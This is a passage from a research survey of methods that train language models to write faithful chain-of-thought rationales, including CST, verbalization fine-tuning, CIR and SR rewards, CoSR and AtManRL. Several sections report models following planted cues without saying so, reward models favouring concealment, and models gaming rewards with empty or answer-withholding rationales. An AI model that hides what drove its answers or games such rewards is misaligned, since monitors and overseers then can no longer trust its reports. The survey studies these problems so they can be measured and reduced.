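LIFT's answer term may also work against the rest of its loss. Swaroop and colleagues describe the term as supervision with the correct answer. If that answer follows an altered rationale that leads to a different answer, the model learns to continue reasoning from the error but to disregard that reasoning when it answers. A higher answer weight would then improve accuracy partly by making answers depend less on the rationale, which matches the pattern in the table.

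### Carrying on from a bad step

Consider again the rolls question, in which LIFT replaces "3 × 12 = 36" with "5 × 12 = 60". The model might continue in any of these ways:

- It subtracts 6 from 60 and answers 54. The probability of 30 collapses, so the score is high and LIFT probably keeps the example.
- It writes "But there are only 3 trays, so 3 × 12 = 36", subtracts 6 and answers 30. The score is near zero and LIFT discards the example.
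- It says nothing about the error and answers 30 anyway. The score is again near zero and LIFT discards the example.

Discarding the silent recovery makes sense because the answer contradicts the written reasoning. But LIFT's score depends only on the final answer, so LIFT also discards the open correction, which a reader would want to see.

The filter doesn't remove every recovery. If the original answer's probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, the score is 0.59 and LIFT keeps the example, even though that answer may still be the most likely one. Discarding a correction also doesn't penalise it directly, as using it as a rejected text in DPO would. However, SFT makes the kept examples more probable, and most of them continue from a false step without objecting to it, so the model is trained on few corrections.

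A fairly simple remedy could be to have a second model read the discarded examples and put those that contain an explicit correction back into the training data. These examples would still teach the model to make its answer agree with its reasoning, since a stated correction links the two. The scores would probably rise less, because the model would recover from more of the edits in the test.

Swaroop and colleagues ask a Qwen3-4B model, before and after LIFT, whether it would be unusual to play happy hardcore, a fast style of dance music, at a funeral. Both versions correctly answer yes. Before LIFT, no edit to the model's rationale affects the answer, but after it, replacing any of the three steps in the rationale makes the right answer about 20 times less likely.

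But according to the question, funerals are sombre and typically don't involve dancing, while raves, where the music comes from, are energetic and upbeat. A careful reader should trust the question over a rationale step that contradicts it. Training has made the model more likely to follow the rationale instead. This makes its answer easier to trace to what it wrote, but it also makes one bad step more likely to lead to a wrong answer.

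## February 2026: rewarding rationales that predict answers to changed questions

CSR, FRIT and LIFT edit a rationale and train on what happens to the answer, whereas Peter Hase and Christopher Potts edit the question. In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a simulator reads a model's rationale and tries to predict how the model will answer a changed version of the question. Counterfactual simulation training (CST) rewards rationales that lead to correct predictions. In LAS, earlier work that Hase also led, the simulator only had to predict the answer that came with the rationale. A rationale can state that answer outright, but it can't as easily reveal the answer to a question the model hasn't been given yet.

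If a professor's opinion in the question sways the model, CST gives a high reward to a rationale that attributes the answer to that opinion, because the rationale lets the simulator predict a different answer when the opinion is removed. CST doesn't train the model to resist the opinion. If the opinion made no difference, the rationale earns its reward by not attributing the answer to it.

### One question in five steps

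One question asks how the Sun's pull on Mars would change if the Sun were twice as massive. Option A is "four times as much" and option B, the right answer, is "twice as much". A comment planted next to option A as a cue reads "correct answer, do not show to LLM". CST would use this question as follows.

1. **Make a pair.** The question with the comment is the original, and the same question without it is the changed version. In a separate kind of training, a language model writes the changed questions, for example by asking about a different substance or turning "most" into "least".
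2. **Sample.** The model in training, here OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b, answers both versions. It answers A with the comment and B without it. Its rationale for A merely asserts that A is correct.
3. **Score.** The simulator predicts the answer to the changed question twice, once after reading the rationale and once from the original answer alone.
4. **Rewrite.** If the rationale led to a wrong prediction, an untrained copy of the model rewrites it. The new text argues for B, says that the comment is the reason for switching, and ends with A. The copy gets up to ten attempts to produce a text from which the simulator predicts B.
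5. **Train.** The model learns to write the new rationale and to avoid the old one. Steps 2 to 5 then start again with the updated model, for up to six rounds.

After CST, gpt-oss-120b generates a rationale that calculates that doubling the Sun's mass doubles the force, notes that the comment "seems wrong physically", and chooses A because the comment gives that answer. The answer is still wrong, but the rationale now shows that it came from the comment.

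The two scores in step 3 are

F(with rationale) = 1 if g(x, r, y, x′) = y′, otherwise 0

F(answer only) = 1 if g(x, y, x′) = y′, otherwise 0

Here x, r and y are the original question, the rationale and the answer, x′ is the changed question, y′ is the model's answer to it, and g is the simulator's prediction. Together they determine the reward R:

| Prediction with the rationale | Prediction from the answer alone | R |
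|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | 5 |
| Right | Right | 1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | −1 |
| Wrong | Right | −5 |

In the Mars example, the simulator would presumably predict A both times at first, for a reward of −1. The rewritten rationale corrects the prediction and raises the reward to 5.

The training loss has a term for the good rationale r⁺ and one for the bad rationale r⁻:

L = −|R⁺| log p(r⁺, y⁺ | x) − λ |R⁻| log(1 − p(r⁻, y⁻ | x) + ε)

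The first term is the ordinary SFT loss, weighted by the reward. The second is an unlikelihood loss, which grows as the bad text becomes more probable. λ is 0.4, and ε is a tiny number that keeps the logarithm finite. Hase and Potts write the same signed R in both terms. A negative R would reverse the second term and make bad rationales more likely, so the version here uses the absolute value of R.

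If p is the probability of a whole text, the second term has almost no effect on training. A text of 100 tokens that each have a probability of 0.9 has an overall probability of about 0.00003, so the term's loss and gradient are both close to zero. This would explain why Hase and Potts saw little difference between λ values of 0.1, 0.4 and 1. Applying the term token by token would avoid the problem, and their code may do that. They also found that their reward scheme beats plain fine-tuning on the good rationales, but this comparison removed the negative examples and the weights together, so it is unclear whether the negative examples help.

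Some apparent cue effects may also be due to chance, because a single pair of answers determines whether a cue is counted as having an effect. On MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions, two runs of gpt-oss-120b on the same question disagreed 4% of the time, while the training cues changed its answer 35% of the time. Up to one in nine of these apparent effects could therefore be random, and rewriting those rationales trains the model to attribute its answer to a cue that had no effect.

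### The G-mean

Most cues leave most answers unchanged, so a simulator can often be right by always predicting that removing the cue makes no difference. Hase and Potts therefore measure success on cues mainly with the G-mean:

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

Recall is the share of cue-induced changes that the simulator identifies. Specificity is the share of unaffected answers that it correctly treats as unaffected.

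Suppose a cue changed 200 of 1,000 answers. A simulator that always predicts "no effect" is right 80% of the time, but its recall and G-mean are both zero. If better rationales let it identify 100 of the 200 changes, with 80 false alarms among the other 800 answers, its accuracy rises only to 82%, but its recall is 50% and its specificity 90%, which gives a G-mean of 67%.

### Large gains on cues and small ones elsewhere

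Hase and Potts used gpt-oss-120b for their main experiments and three Qwen3 models, with 4 to 235 billion parameters, for others. The questions all had two options and came from MMLU, SNLI (which asks whether one sentence follows from another), two parts of the ETHICS dataset and a set of legal questions. They usually trained on 1,000 questions, tested on 2,000 and averaged the results of five runs. The simulator was either Qwen3-235B or DeepSeek-V3.

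On SNLI with cues, the simulator's accuracy rose by 35 points. Its recall rose from 12% to 87% with a false-alarm rate of 3%, which gives a G-mean of about 92% after training. The gains in accuracy and recall are consistent if the cues changed nearly half of the model's answers. In a second set of experiments on four datasets, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. Predictions from the answer alone hardly improved, so the gain came from the rationales.

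The skill also carried over to new cues and subjects. On MMLU, the G-mean reached 81% for six cues that never appeared in training, including an answer from a ouija board and a plea from someone about to lose their job. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, trained only on MMLU, went from 25% to 72% on medical exam questions.

The gain on model-written questions was much smaller, about 2 points of accuracy on SNLI, and the rationales account for only part of it. Before training, reading the rationale made the simulator 1.5 points more accurate than seeing the answer alone. After training, this advantage was 2.4 points on SNLI and 3 points on one part of ETHICS. On the other part of ETHICS and on the legal questions, the simulator improved because the answers themselves became more predictable. On MMLU, the simulator got slightly worse. The test conditions also favoured rationales, because Hase and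 Potts selected changed questions on which the model and the simulator disagreed, where a rationale can help most.

The contrast makes sense because a rationale has to convey more for model-written questions than for cues. With two options and a visible cue, it only has to state whether the cue changed the answer, which a stock sentence can do. A model-written question could vary almost anything, so the rationale would have to describe how the model handles the topic in general. A further experiment by Hase and Potts supports this explanation. They put the cue in the changed question instead of the original, so the model had to describe in advance how it would react. The model could only guess which cue to discuss, and when it discussed the wrong one, the rationale didn't help the simulator. Training on cues did not improve results on model-written questions, nor vice versa.

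Choosing the changes to questions more carefully might help. Anthropic's CHIVE pipeline starts from surprising behavior on realistic prompts and looks for edits that reveal its cause. It measures each edit over 30 responses, which should reduce the effect of chance variation. Models trained to predict how such edits would change their behavior also got better at it in held-out settings. However, this method trains the predictions and not the rationale a model writes before answering.

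CST also largely failed on cues against an option, such as a professor saying the answer is not B. For Qwen3-235B, the G-mean rose only from 53% to 57% on these cues, while it rose from 34% to 72% on cues in favour of an option. The model had trained on the same four dissuading cues and fitted the training examples perfectly, but didn't generalise to new questions. A shortage of examples is an unlikely cause, since dissuading cues changed almost as many of its answers (18%) as persuading cues did (22%). Hase and Potts point to earlier findings that language models handle negation badly. A rationale from a CST-trained model is weak evidence about the influence of dissuading cues.

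### Cheaper alternatives

Asking for honest rationales helps a little. Hase and Potts tried four prompts on Qwen3-235B. The best one, which described the simulation test to the model, raised the G-mean on MMLU by 11 points, compared with 36 for CST. A prompt that quoted a definition of faithfulness and told the model to leave out nothing important helped less. For gpt-oss-120b, they varied the amount of reasoning instead, and more reasoning did not reliably help.

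They also tried reinforcement learning without rewriting, where the model had to find good rationales among eight samples per question. This took more than ten hours to reach a G-mean of 78%, compared with two hours for CST, and stalled at around 67% on unseen cues. It also lengthened the average rationale from 137 words to 187, while CST left the length about the same. Rewriting almost always succeeds for cues, but for model-written questions it still fails in 20% to 30% of cases after ten attempts, so CST samples 16 rationales for each of those questions.

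### Verbalization fine-tuning

The closest earlier method is verbalization fine-tuning (VFT), which Turpin, Arditi and colleagues designed to prepare models for reinforcement learning with a faulty reward (*Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, 2025). They planted cues that pointed to wrong answers and looked for cases where a cue changed Llama 3.1 8B's answer but the rationale didn't mention it. For each case, Claude Sonnet 4 edited the rationale Llama had written without the cue so that it switched to the wrong answer and gave the cue as the reason. They then trained Llama on the edited rationales with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

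The next stage was reinforcement learning on MMLU questions. In 90% of them, a cue pointed to a wrong answer, and choosing that answer was rewarded. VFT had used two kinds of cue, and the table gives averages for five others. The last column is the share of all answers that followed a cue without acknowledging it.

| Preparation | Hint acknowledgment before RL | Hint acknowledgment after RL | Unacknowledged cue use after RL |
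|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 11% | 88% |
| Training to ignore cues | 4% | 1% | 99% |
| VFT | 43% | 94% | 6% |

All three models ended up following almost every cue, so the differences in the last column come from how often they acknowledged the cues. Training the model to ignore cues worked until following them was rewarded. The model then exploited the cues and hardly ever mentioned doing so.

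The 94% figure is weak evidence that the model can tell when a cue matters, because by the end cues always determined its answer, and a model that always mentions the cue would be right every time. Turpin and colleagues tested this ability using balanced accuracy, the average of recall and specificity. It rose from 68% to 77% during reinforcement learning, then fell to 57% as the model began crediting the cue in nearly every case. The acknowledgments also became less informative. Earlier ones often named both the answer the evidence favoured and the one the cue suggested, while later ones tended to mention only that there was a hint.

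Hase and Potts compared CST with VFT on MMLU using gpt-oss-120b. The simulator identified more of the changes that cues had caused, with fewer false alarms, after CST than after VFT. This is probably because VFT rewards only imitation of the edited texts, while CST repeatedly checks the model's own rationales against its behavior. But the comparison appears to cover only VFT's fine-tuning stage, and in the original experiments more than half of the rise in acknowledgment came from the reinforcement learning that followed.

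### Accuracy and reliance on cues

CST usually lowered task accuracy by 1 or 2 points, which Hase and Potts think a reward for correct answers would prevent. In another test, they trained gpt-oss-120b on school science questions. Accuracy stayed at 98.5% on those questions and went from 90.2% to 90.1% on harder science questions, while the G-mean rose from 61% to 84%. CST lowers accuracy far less than LIFT does without its answer weight.

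However, they measured the loss of accuracy on questions without cues. A model that openly follows the false comment about Mars would show no loss, even though it answers wrongly whenever such a comment appears. VFT reduced accuracy slightly more. Llama's accuracy without cues fell from 73% to 70% after VFT, and then to 63% after reinforcement learning, compared with 65% for the model that skipped VFT.

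Hase and Potts present CST as neutral about which evidence a model should rely on, but this neutrality depends on the size of the reward. A rationale can earn a reward of 5 only if the simulator would have been wrong without it, which usually means that the cue changed the answer. Training on that example makes both the acknowledgment and the cued answer more likely. Hase and Potts report that a reward above 5 can increase reliance on cues, that 5 keeps it roughly constant in large enough models, and that a lower reward can reduce it while the simulator still improves. Constant reliance is useful in an experiment because any gain must then come from reporting, but someone training a model for use would presumably prefer the lower reward.

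Before reinforcement learning, VFT slightly increased the model's reliance on cues. Turpin and colleagues also warn that on harder tasks, training a model to write about exploits might help it find ones it would otherwise have missed.

### Telling a reward model what changed the answer

Much training relies on a reward model, which scores responses roughly as a human judge would. Its only input is the text, so it can't tell whether a rationale leaves something out. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025), in *Truthful or Fabricated?*, show that this can favour concealment. In one of their tasks, the prompt contains the solution to a maths problem and an instruction not to use it. Reward models gave lower scores to correct answers whose rationales mentioned using the solution than to correct answers whose rationales didn't. Using a reward model to select the best of 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B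 raised accuracy from 75.2% to 93.6%, but lowered the share of rationales that acknowledged the solution from 2.7% to 1.7%.

To fix this, they run the model again without the forbidden information. If the answer changes, they add a sentence to the response stating that the model used that information, before the reward model scores it. They then rank ten responses per question and use the best and worst as a pair for DPO.

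In a second task, the model fills a gap with a male or female pronoun, under instructions not to rely on stereotypes about occupations. Here the second run replaces the occupation with a neutral word such as "person". Ferreira and colleagues call a rationale unfaithful if it doesn't acknowledge the forbidden information and the model gives the correct (or stereotypical) answer only when that information is present. The table gives the percentage of unfaithful rationales with the larger of their two reward models.

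| Training | Maths | Pronouns |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.8 | 13.7 |
| DPO, ordinary reward model | 27.2 | 20.8 |
| DPO, confession added whenever the answer changed | 28.3 | 10.7 |
| DPO, confession added only if the correct or stereotypical answer was lost | 23.6 | 12.3 |

The method clearly helps with pronouns and does little for maths. It also has a different aim from CST. The method adds the confession to every response whose answer changed, even when the rationale already admits the influence, so the reward model may learn to penalise rule-breaking whether or not the rationale discloses it. Training therefore discourages use of the forbidden information more directly than it encourages disclosure. The percentages in the table could fall because the model uses the information less or because it discloses that use more. Acknowledgment typically rose compared with ordinary DPO, so the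 improvement probably isn't all due to less rule-breaking.

### Rewarding disclosure

In *Learning to Be Monitored* (October 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues extend this kind of training beyond planted answers and two-option questions. Their interventions also include new facts, pressure to do badly on a test and incentives to deceive. They tried three methods on models with 4 to 24 billion parameters. Two of the methods use a copy of the model that is privately instructed to explain the intervention's role. The copy supplies example texts in one method and token-by-token guidance in the other. The third method is reinforcement learning with GRPO, in which one judge checks whether the answer matches what the intervention was meant to produce, and another checks whether the rationale attributes the answer to the intervention.

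| Answer matches the intervention's target | Rationale credits the intervention | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | +4 |
| Yes | No | −2 |
| No | Yes | −2 |
| No | No | 0 |

This reward favours complying with an intervention as well as disclosing it. Suppose an intervention gives the model a reason to lie, and the model lies and explains why in one of four sampled responses, lies without explaining in another, and tells the truth in the other two. The rewards are 4, −2, 0 and 0, and the GRPO formula gives advantages of about +1.6, −1.1, −0.2 and −0.2, so training makes the open lie more likely and the honest answers slightly less likely. CST has a milder form of this problem and manages it through the size of the reward. Here, a positive reward for honest answers that explain why the model rejects the pressure could reduce it.

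Fu and colleagues also show that monitoring scores can overstate success, because some answers that match the target would have matched it without the intervention. Suppose 80% of answers match with the intervention and 20% without it. The intervention must then have caused at least three quarters of the matches. If a monitor flags 60% of the matching answers, its detection rate for those the intervention caused could be as high as 0.60 / 0.75 = 80%, if it flagged only those, or as low as (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 47%, if it also flagged every other match. A commonly used score takes the upper bound.

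They multiplied each bound by specificity and compared the resulting scores before and after training, for every combination of three methods, three models and three monitors. The score based on the upper bound rose in all 27 combinations, and the score based on the lower bound rose in 26. Gains in the upper-bound score ranged from 0.01 to 30.5 points, with the largest coming from reinforcement learning on Mistral Small.

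One test prompt asks how to advertise a VPN app that secretly collects data, and adds that the model's promotion depends on downloads. Before training, a Qwen model wrote that it must refuse to deceive, then recommended advertising the app's privacy. After training with any of the three methods, it still recommended advertising privacy, but its rationale linked this to the pressure for downloads, which lets a monitor detect the deception. Fu and colleagues caution that higher scores do not establish that rationales are more faithful.

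### Better reports without proven dependence

All of these methods change the input but not the rationale, so their results can't show whether the answer depends on the rationale. CST would give the same reward to a model that chooses A as soon as it reads the comment and then accurately describes doing so as to a model that chooses its answer while writing the rationale.

The tests from earlier sections would give confusing results on the Mars rationale, which argues for B and then answers A. Adding an error to the physics should not change the answer, because the answer comes from the comment, so the adding-mistakes test would count the rationale as unfaithful. Cutting the rationale off after the physics might change the answer to B, which would count as evidence that it is faithful. Replacing the whole rationale with dots would probably leave the answer at A, since the comment was enough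 to produce A before training. The rationale could be an accurate report in all three cases.

CST may still make answers depend more on one sentence of the rationale. When a cue has changed the answer, the rewritten rationale states the switch just before the answer, so the model is trained to follow that statement. Editing the statement might well change the answer, but this would resemble the copying that SCOTT may have encouraged and would not mean that the model uses the earlier reasoning. Hase and Potts report no test of this.

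In *Position*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish between training a model's descriptions of itself to match its behavior and training its behavior to match those descriptions. CST and VFT do the first, whereas FRODO, CSR and LIFT are closer to the second, since they train answers to follow the text. On the evidence so far, CST makes rationales more accurate about the kinds of influence it trains on, but it has not been shown to make answers depend more on the rationales. In October 2026, researchers tested the converse, whether training on edited rationales improves hint acknowledgment. For someone who wants to know if the professor swayed the model, an accurate report matters more than whether the answer depends on the rationale, and the report could remain accurate even if the model no longer needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer.

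## March and April 2026: adding a reward for causal importance to reinforcement learning

RLVR, which usually rewards only the final answer, is now a standard part of training reasoning models. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) studied how RLVR affects rationales. Their team included Hase and Potts, who devised CST. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on each of 40 tasks from Reasoning Gym, a collection of generated puzzles and exercises such as rotating a matrix or solving a small sudoku. Causal importance, their term for how much the answer depends on the rationale, fell on 19 tasks. Sufficiency, or whether another model can get an answer from the rationale alone, fell on 17.

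Some rationales came to contain almost no reasoning. After training on futoshiki, a number puzzle, a Llama model's whole rationale was "reasoning process here", a placeholder copied from its prompt. Qwen's rationales for small sudokus restated the rules without filling in any numbers.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without any reasoning. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, accuracy was about 5 points lower on average with reasoning than without it. On the other tasks, it was 18 points higher with reasoning. The low scores therefore indicated tasks where the model was writing rationales that did not help it answer correctly.

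### Causal importance: when the model becomes confident

To calculate Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), Yu and colleagues cut a rationale off after each token and make the model answer at once. Let p_k be the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens, and p_T its probability after all T tokens. Then

CIR = (1/T) Σ JS(p_k, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities with their average m:

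JS(p, q) = ½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)

Each probability here stands for a distribution over two outcomes, the original answer and everything else. Unlike KL, the divergence in CSR's loss, JS cannot exceed 1 (with base-2 logarithms), so a reward based on it can't grow indefinitely.

Take the earlier question of how many rolls are left after people eat 6 from 3 trays of 12. One rationale states the answer first: "There are 30 left, because 3 × 12 = 36 and 36 − 6 = 30." Another works towards it: "3 trays of 12 hold 36 rolls. People ate 6, which leaves 30." Suppose the model gives 30 a probability of 0.2 until the text settles the matter and 0.9 from then on. JS is 0.40 at a cut where the probability is 0.2, and zero where it is 0.9. With ten evenly spaced cuts, the scores might be:

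| Rationale | Cuts at 0.2 | Cuts at 0.9 | CIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer first | 1 | 9 | 0.04 |
| Answer last | 9 | 1 | 0.36 |

Both use the same arithmetic, but the scores differ ninefold. CIR thus measures how late the model becomes confident, which can depend on where the rationale states the answer. Scores also depend on how easy the answer is to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a model that stays at 50% until the last step and then becomes certain scores at most 0.31. Yu and colleagues reduced this problem by favouring tasks with many possible answers.

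### Sufficiency: what a reader could work out

To compute Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the rationale and give the rest to a verifier, GPT-4o mini. The verifier follows the rationale to an answer twice, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

If the rationale is "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = …", the verifier should reach 30 with or without the question, so SR is 1. If it is "Multiply the trays by the rolls in each, then subtract what people ate", the verifier needs the numbers in the question to reach 30, so SR is 0. As written, the formula also gives 1 when the verifier finds no answer in either case, but the code presumably treats that as a failure.

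SR doesn't measure dependence, because the model under study answers only once. It is closer to the simulator tests behind LAS, but its formula compares the verifier's two answers with each other, not with the model's answer. In one example from the paper, a rationale about base-16 arithmetic calculates 0x45befea53 but then gives the answer as −0xa. If the verifier answered 0x45befea53 both times, the rationale would get full marks, even though the model answered −0xa.

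### When rewarding answers is enough

CIR and SR rose reliably only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. Across all 40 tasks, changes in accuracy correlated weakly with changes in CIR (rank correlation 0.17) and more strongly with changes in SR (0.57). Han and colleagues also found only a weak link between accuracy and their measure of faithfulness after controlling for model and task.

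Rationales that scored high at the start of training also tended to score high at the end. This suggests that training on answers reinforces whatever use the model already makes of its reasoning. The results for two other sizes of Qwen and one Llama model were broadly similar, although SR generally rose in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen.

The hardest level of MATH, a set of competition problems, was an exception to the declines: training on answers alone raised accuracy from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42. Yu and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about the area of the region where y ≥ |x| and y ≤ 3 − |x|. After training, the model writes a longer and more concrete rationale and gives the correct answer, 4.5. But the rationale describes the region as a triangle with a base of 6 and a height of 1.5, when it is actually a square that happens to have the same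 area. A verifier could follow this rationale to 4.5, and the model's answer may well have depended on it, so rewarding the correct answer also reinforces the incorrect geometry.

### Adding the measures to the reward

Yu and colleagues tried each measure as an extra reward in a separate set of runs:

r = C + α · SR

r = C + β · CIR

C is the task's usual score for the answer, between 0 and 1. To save computation, they calculated CIR from ten segments of the rationale instead of every token. SR requires two verifier calls per rationale, so in those runs they sampled four outputs per question instead of eight.

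Each reward raised the measure it targeted and generally the other too, while final accuracy stayed close to that of training on answers alone. A weight of 1.0 gave the best balance for both α and β among the values tried. The rationales contained more intermediate steps and explicit calculations than before.

Unlike CSR, this method uses altered rationales only to compute a score, and training then makes high-scoring rationales more likely. The alterations are cuts that introduce no false steps. The method therefore avoids the main objection to CSR and LIFT, that they train a model to follow bad reasoning.

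However, a model can get a high CIR without reasoning well, since it only has to withhold the answer until the end. In one example, a CIR-trained model has to find the fewest swaps that make a string of 0s and 1s alternate. It fills two lists of about 20 entries with three-digit numbers from no visible source, then writes "The answer is: 557". If the string is as long as the lists, it could never need that many swaps. The final answer probably depends only on the sentence in the rationale that states it. Models may also learn to write less. Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) later found in *CRoS* that a CIR reward cut rationales to an average of 316 tokens, compared with 1,890 for the outcome reward alone.

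The reward may contribute to such results because it gives credit for CIR even when the answer is wrong. Suppose all four sampled answers to a question are wrong, and their rationales have CIR scores of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2. With a reward for correctness alone, the model would learn nothing from this question. With β = 1, the GRPO formula gives advantages of about −0.6, −0.6, −0.6 and +1.7. GRPO divides by the spread of the rewards, so even a small difference in CIR produces a full-sized update, which here makes a wrong answer more likely. Restricting the CIR term to correct answers would prevent this. Yu and colleagues report that neither extra reward reliably improved accuracy on tasks where the model's accuracy started near zero. They attribute this to the rewards adding no information about the task.

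### Checks on the SR and CIR rewards

A model could raise its SR by copying the question into its rationale, which would give the verifier everything it needs. Yu and colleagues therefore computed a stricter score, SR−, after also removing any paraphrase of the question. SR− still rose during training, so copying doesn't account for the whole gain. They trained these models with the ordinary SR reward, so the result doesn't show how well SR− would work as a reward.

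The other check tested whether the CIR reward lowers accuracy, because the model trained without it appeared to finish slightly ahead in the main experiment. Yu and colleagues trained three more models with the CIR reward, using different random seeds, and averaged eight answers per question. The models' final accuracy was similar to the baseline's, although the baseline learned faster and was ahead at step 30. A large loss in final accuracy is therefore unlikely, but a small one could go undetected with only three runs, and these used a weight of 0.8, not the recommended 1.0. They did not run a similar check for SR because the verifier required too many resources.

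### A few good examples first

Yu and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning before RLVR. They used o3-mini to write rationales for eight tasks on which CIR and SR had ended near zero. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B to imitate these rationales without showing it the answers, then ran RLVR as usual, with a reward for correct answers only. The table gives approximate scores at the end of training.

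| Example rationales | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18 to 0.28 | 0.45 to 0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples, but reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets of examples. So examples improved accuracy, dependence and sufficiency, while the extra rewards left accuracy about the same. Part of the gain in SR came from the instructions to o3-mini, which were to write steps from which a verifier could deduce the answer.

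In the comparison with no reasoning, the model's own rationales had contributed little to its answers on these eight tasks. This seems to be because the model hadn't found a useful way to reason about the tasks, rather than because they didn't require reasoning, since better rationales raised accuracy considerably. For instance, the model had learned to list the operations it would perform on a matrix. After 64 examples and RLVR, it wrote out the matrix after each operation, which gave it intermediate results to use.

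Two examples can hardly teach a model eight puzzles, so the smallest sets probably worked by changing the kind of rationale it wrote, which RLVR could then improve. Imitating correct steps also raised dependence in the CSR experiments. But someone has to supply the good rationales, while a model can earn the CIR reward using only its own.

### Contrastive Step Reinforcement

In March 2026, a month before the CIR paper, Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, proposed a reward based on removing one step at a time. In Contrastive Step Reinforcement (CoSR), the model writes a rationale and an answer, and the algorithm deletes a random step and asks for the answer again:

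| Answer without the step | Reward |
|---|---|
| Different | positive |
| The same | negative |

The paper describes this rule in words and doesn't give the size of the two rewards. The method also makes a pass over the rationale with its steps shuffled, but the paper doesn't explain how the result affects the reward.

The rule would penalise some good reasoning. For example, a model might write the rationale "3 × 12 = 36, 36 − 6 = 30". The answer stays at 30 if the algorithm deletes the first step, because the second still contains it, and also if the algorithm deletes the second, because a competent model can subtract 6 from 36 itself. The model is penalised in either case. Adding a line to check the result would make the answer even harder to change. A model could earn more reward by getting worse at filling gaps, or by writing rationales with no redundancy.

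Basu and Chakraborty tested CoSR on a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, using 200 GSM8K questions and one pass through the data. The average reward was −0.14 with CoSR, compared with −0.34 for GRPO with a reward for correctness alone. They describe average reward as a measure of task performance, but the two methods trained on different rewards, so the figures don't show which model did better unless they are on a common scale. They give no accuracy after training and say they still need to measure how much the answers depend on individual steps.

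A second version adds what the paper calls a Lyapunov guarantee, after a tool from control theory for proving that a system remains stable. V is the average KL divergence between the answer probabilities given the full rationale and those given the rationale with a step removed. The algorithm adjusts any update that would take V below a floor, and the paper argues that this provably preserves faithfulness.

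The paper sets the floor at −0.05. A KL divergence can never be negative, so every model meets this condition, including one that ignores its rationale. The algorithm never had to adjust an update, which the paper presents as evidence that CoSR preserves reasoning by itself. A positive floor could rule out some models, but it would still test only how sensitive the answer probabilities are to missing steps. It would not guarantee sound reasoning or correct answers.

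V also stayed at about 0.0000035 through all 50 training steps. A change of that size would move an answer's probability from 90% to about 89.9%. By the paper's proxy for dependence, removing a reasoning step had almost no effect on the answer at any point in training.

### A conflicting claim about reinforcement learning

The same paper concludes that reinforcement learning makes models depend on their reasoning, which seems to contradict Yu and colleagues. Its main evidence comes from OpenAI's o4-mini. When Basu and Chakraborty removed a single step from o4-mini's rationales about the sentiment of film reviews, the answer changed 88% of the time. When they gave the model the review and only one step, it gave its original answer 1.6% of the time.

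These figures are hard to believe. There were only two possible answers, and the prompt still contained the review, so even guessing should have matched the original answer about half the time. The most likely explanation is that o4-mini often returned no readable answer to the altered prompts, and the scoring counted this as a change.

They also cite two distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, in which removing a step from a GSM8K rationale changed the answer more than 90% of the time. DeepSeek trained these smaller models to imitate R1's rationales and did not apply reinforcement learning to them. If the result is sound, it supports Yu and colleagues' finding about starting from good examples at least as much as it supports reinforcement learning.

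### A reward from attention

To test whether a model uses its rationale, *AtManRL* (Höth, Kersting and colleagues, 2026) changes the model's attention instead of editing the text. Attention is the mechanism by which a model draws on earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The method first weakens attention to every token of the rationale, then adjusts the weakening over 200 small steps to make the answer probable again, leaving the model itself unchanged. Tokens whose attention must be restored presumably matter to the answer, and the reward is meant to be higher when the average token must have more attention restored.

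The printed formula has the opposite effect, since it equals 1 when attention stays weakened and 0 when it is fully restored. The results suggest that the code has the intended sign. Training Llama-3.2-3B this way shortened its rationales by 44% on GSM8K and 46% on MMLU, compared with training on answers alone. On GSM8K, the rationales also had a larger share of numbers and symbols and a smaller share of common words such as "the".

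Accuracy over four attempts hardly changed. The share of questions with at least one correct answer went from 90.0% to 89.6% on GSM8K and from 78.5% to 78.6% on MMLU. However, this measure can miss a fall in the accuracy of a single answer, particularly on multiple-choice questions.

A model can raise the average importance of its tokens by deleting unimportant ones, without depending more on those that remain. Höth and colleagues consider a token's influence on the answer necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness, and they leave testing faithfulness to later work. They also warn that the reward could discourage phrases that models use to start correcting themselves, such as "Wait, let me rethink".

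### A reward from several listeners

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) proposed rewarding rationales that other models can continue. Its method, REMUL, cuts a rationale after 25%, 50% and 75% of its lines, and three listener models continue the reasoning from each cut. The model in training gets a point each time a listener reaches the same answer as the model, whether or not that answer is correct, up to a maximum of nine points.

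Sivakumaran and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B and Phi-4-reasoning-plus on 1,250 questions from BIG-Bench Hard. The table averages Qwen's results over four other sets of reasoning questions. The hints were planted opinions, and the researchers detected acknowledgments by searching for certain words.

| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledgment |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 |
| Reward for correct answers | 54.0 | 63.6 |
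| Reward from listeners | 48.1 | 69.9 |
| Both in one reward | 49.8 | 63.7 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 |

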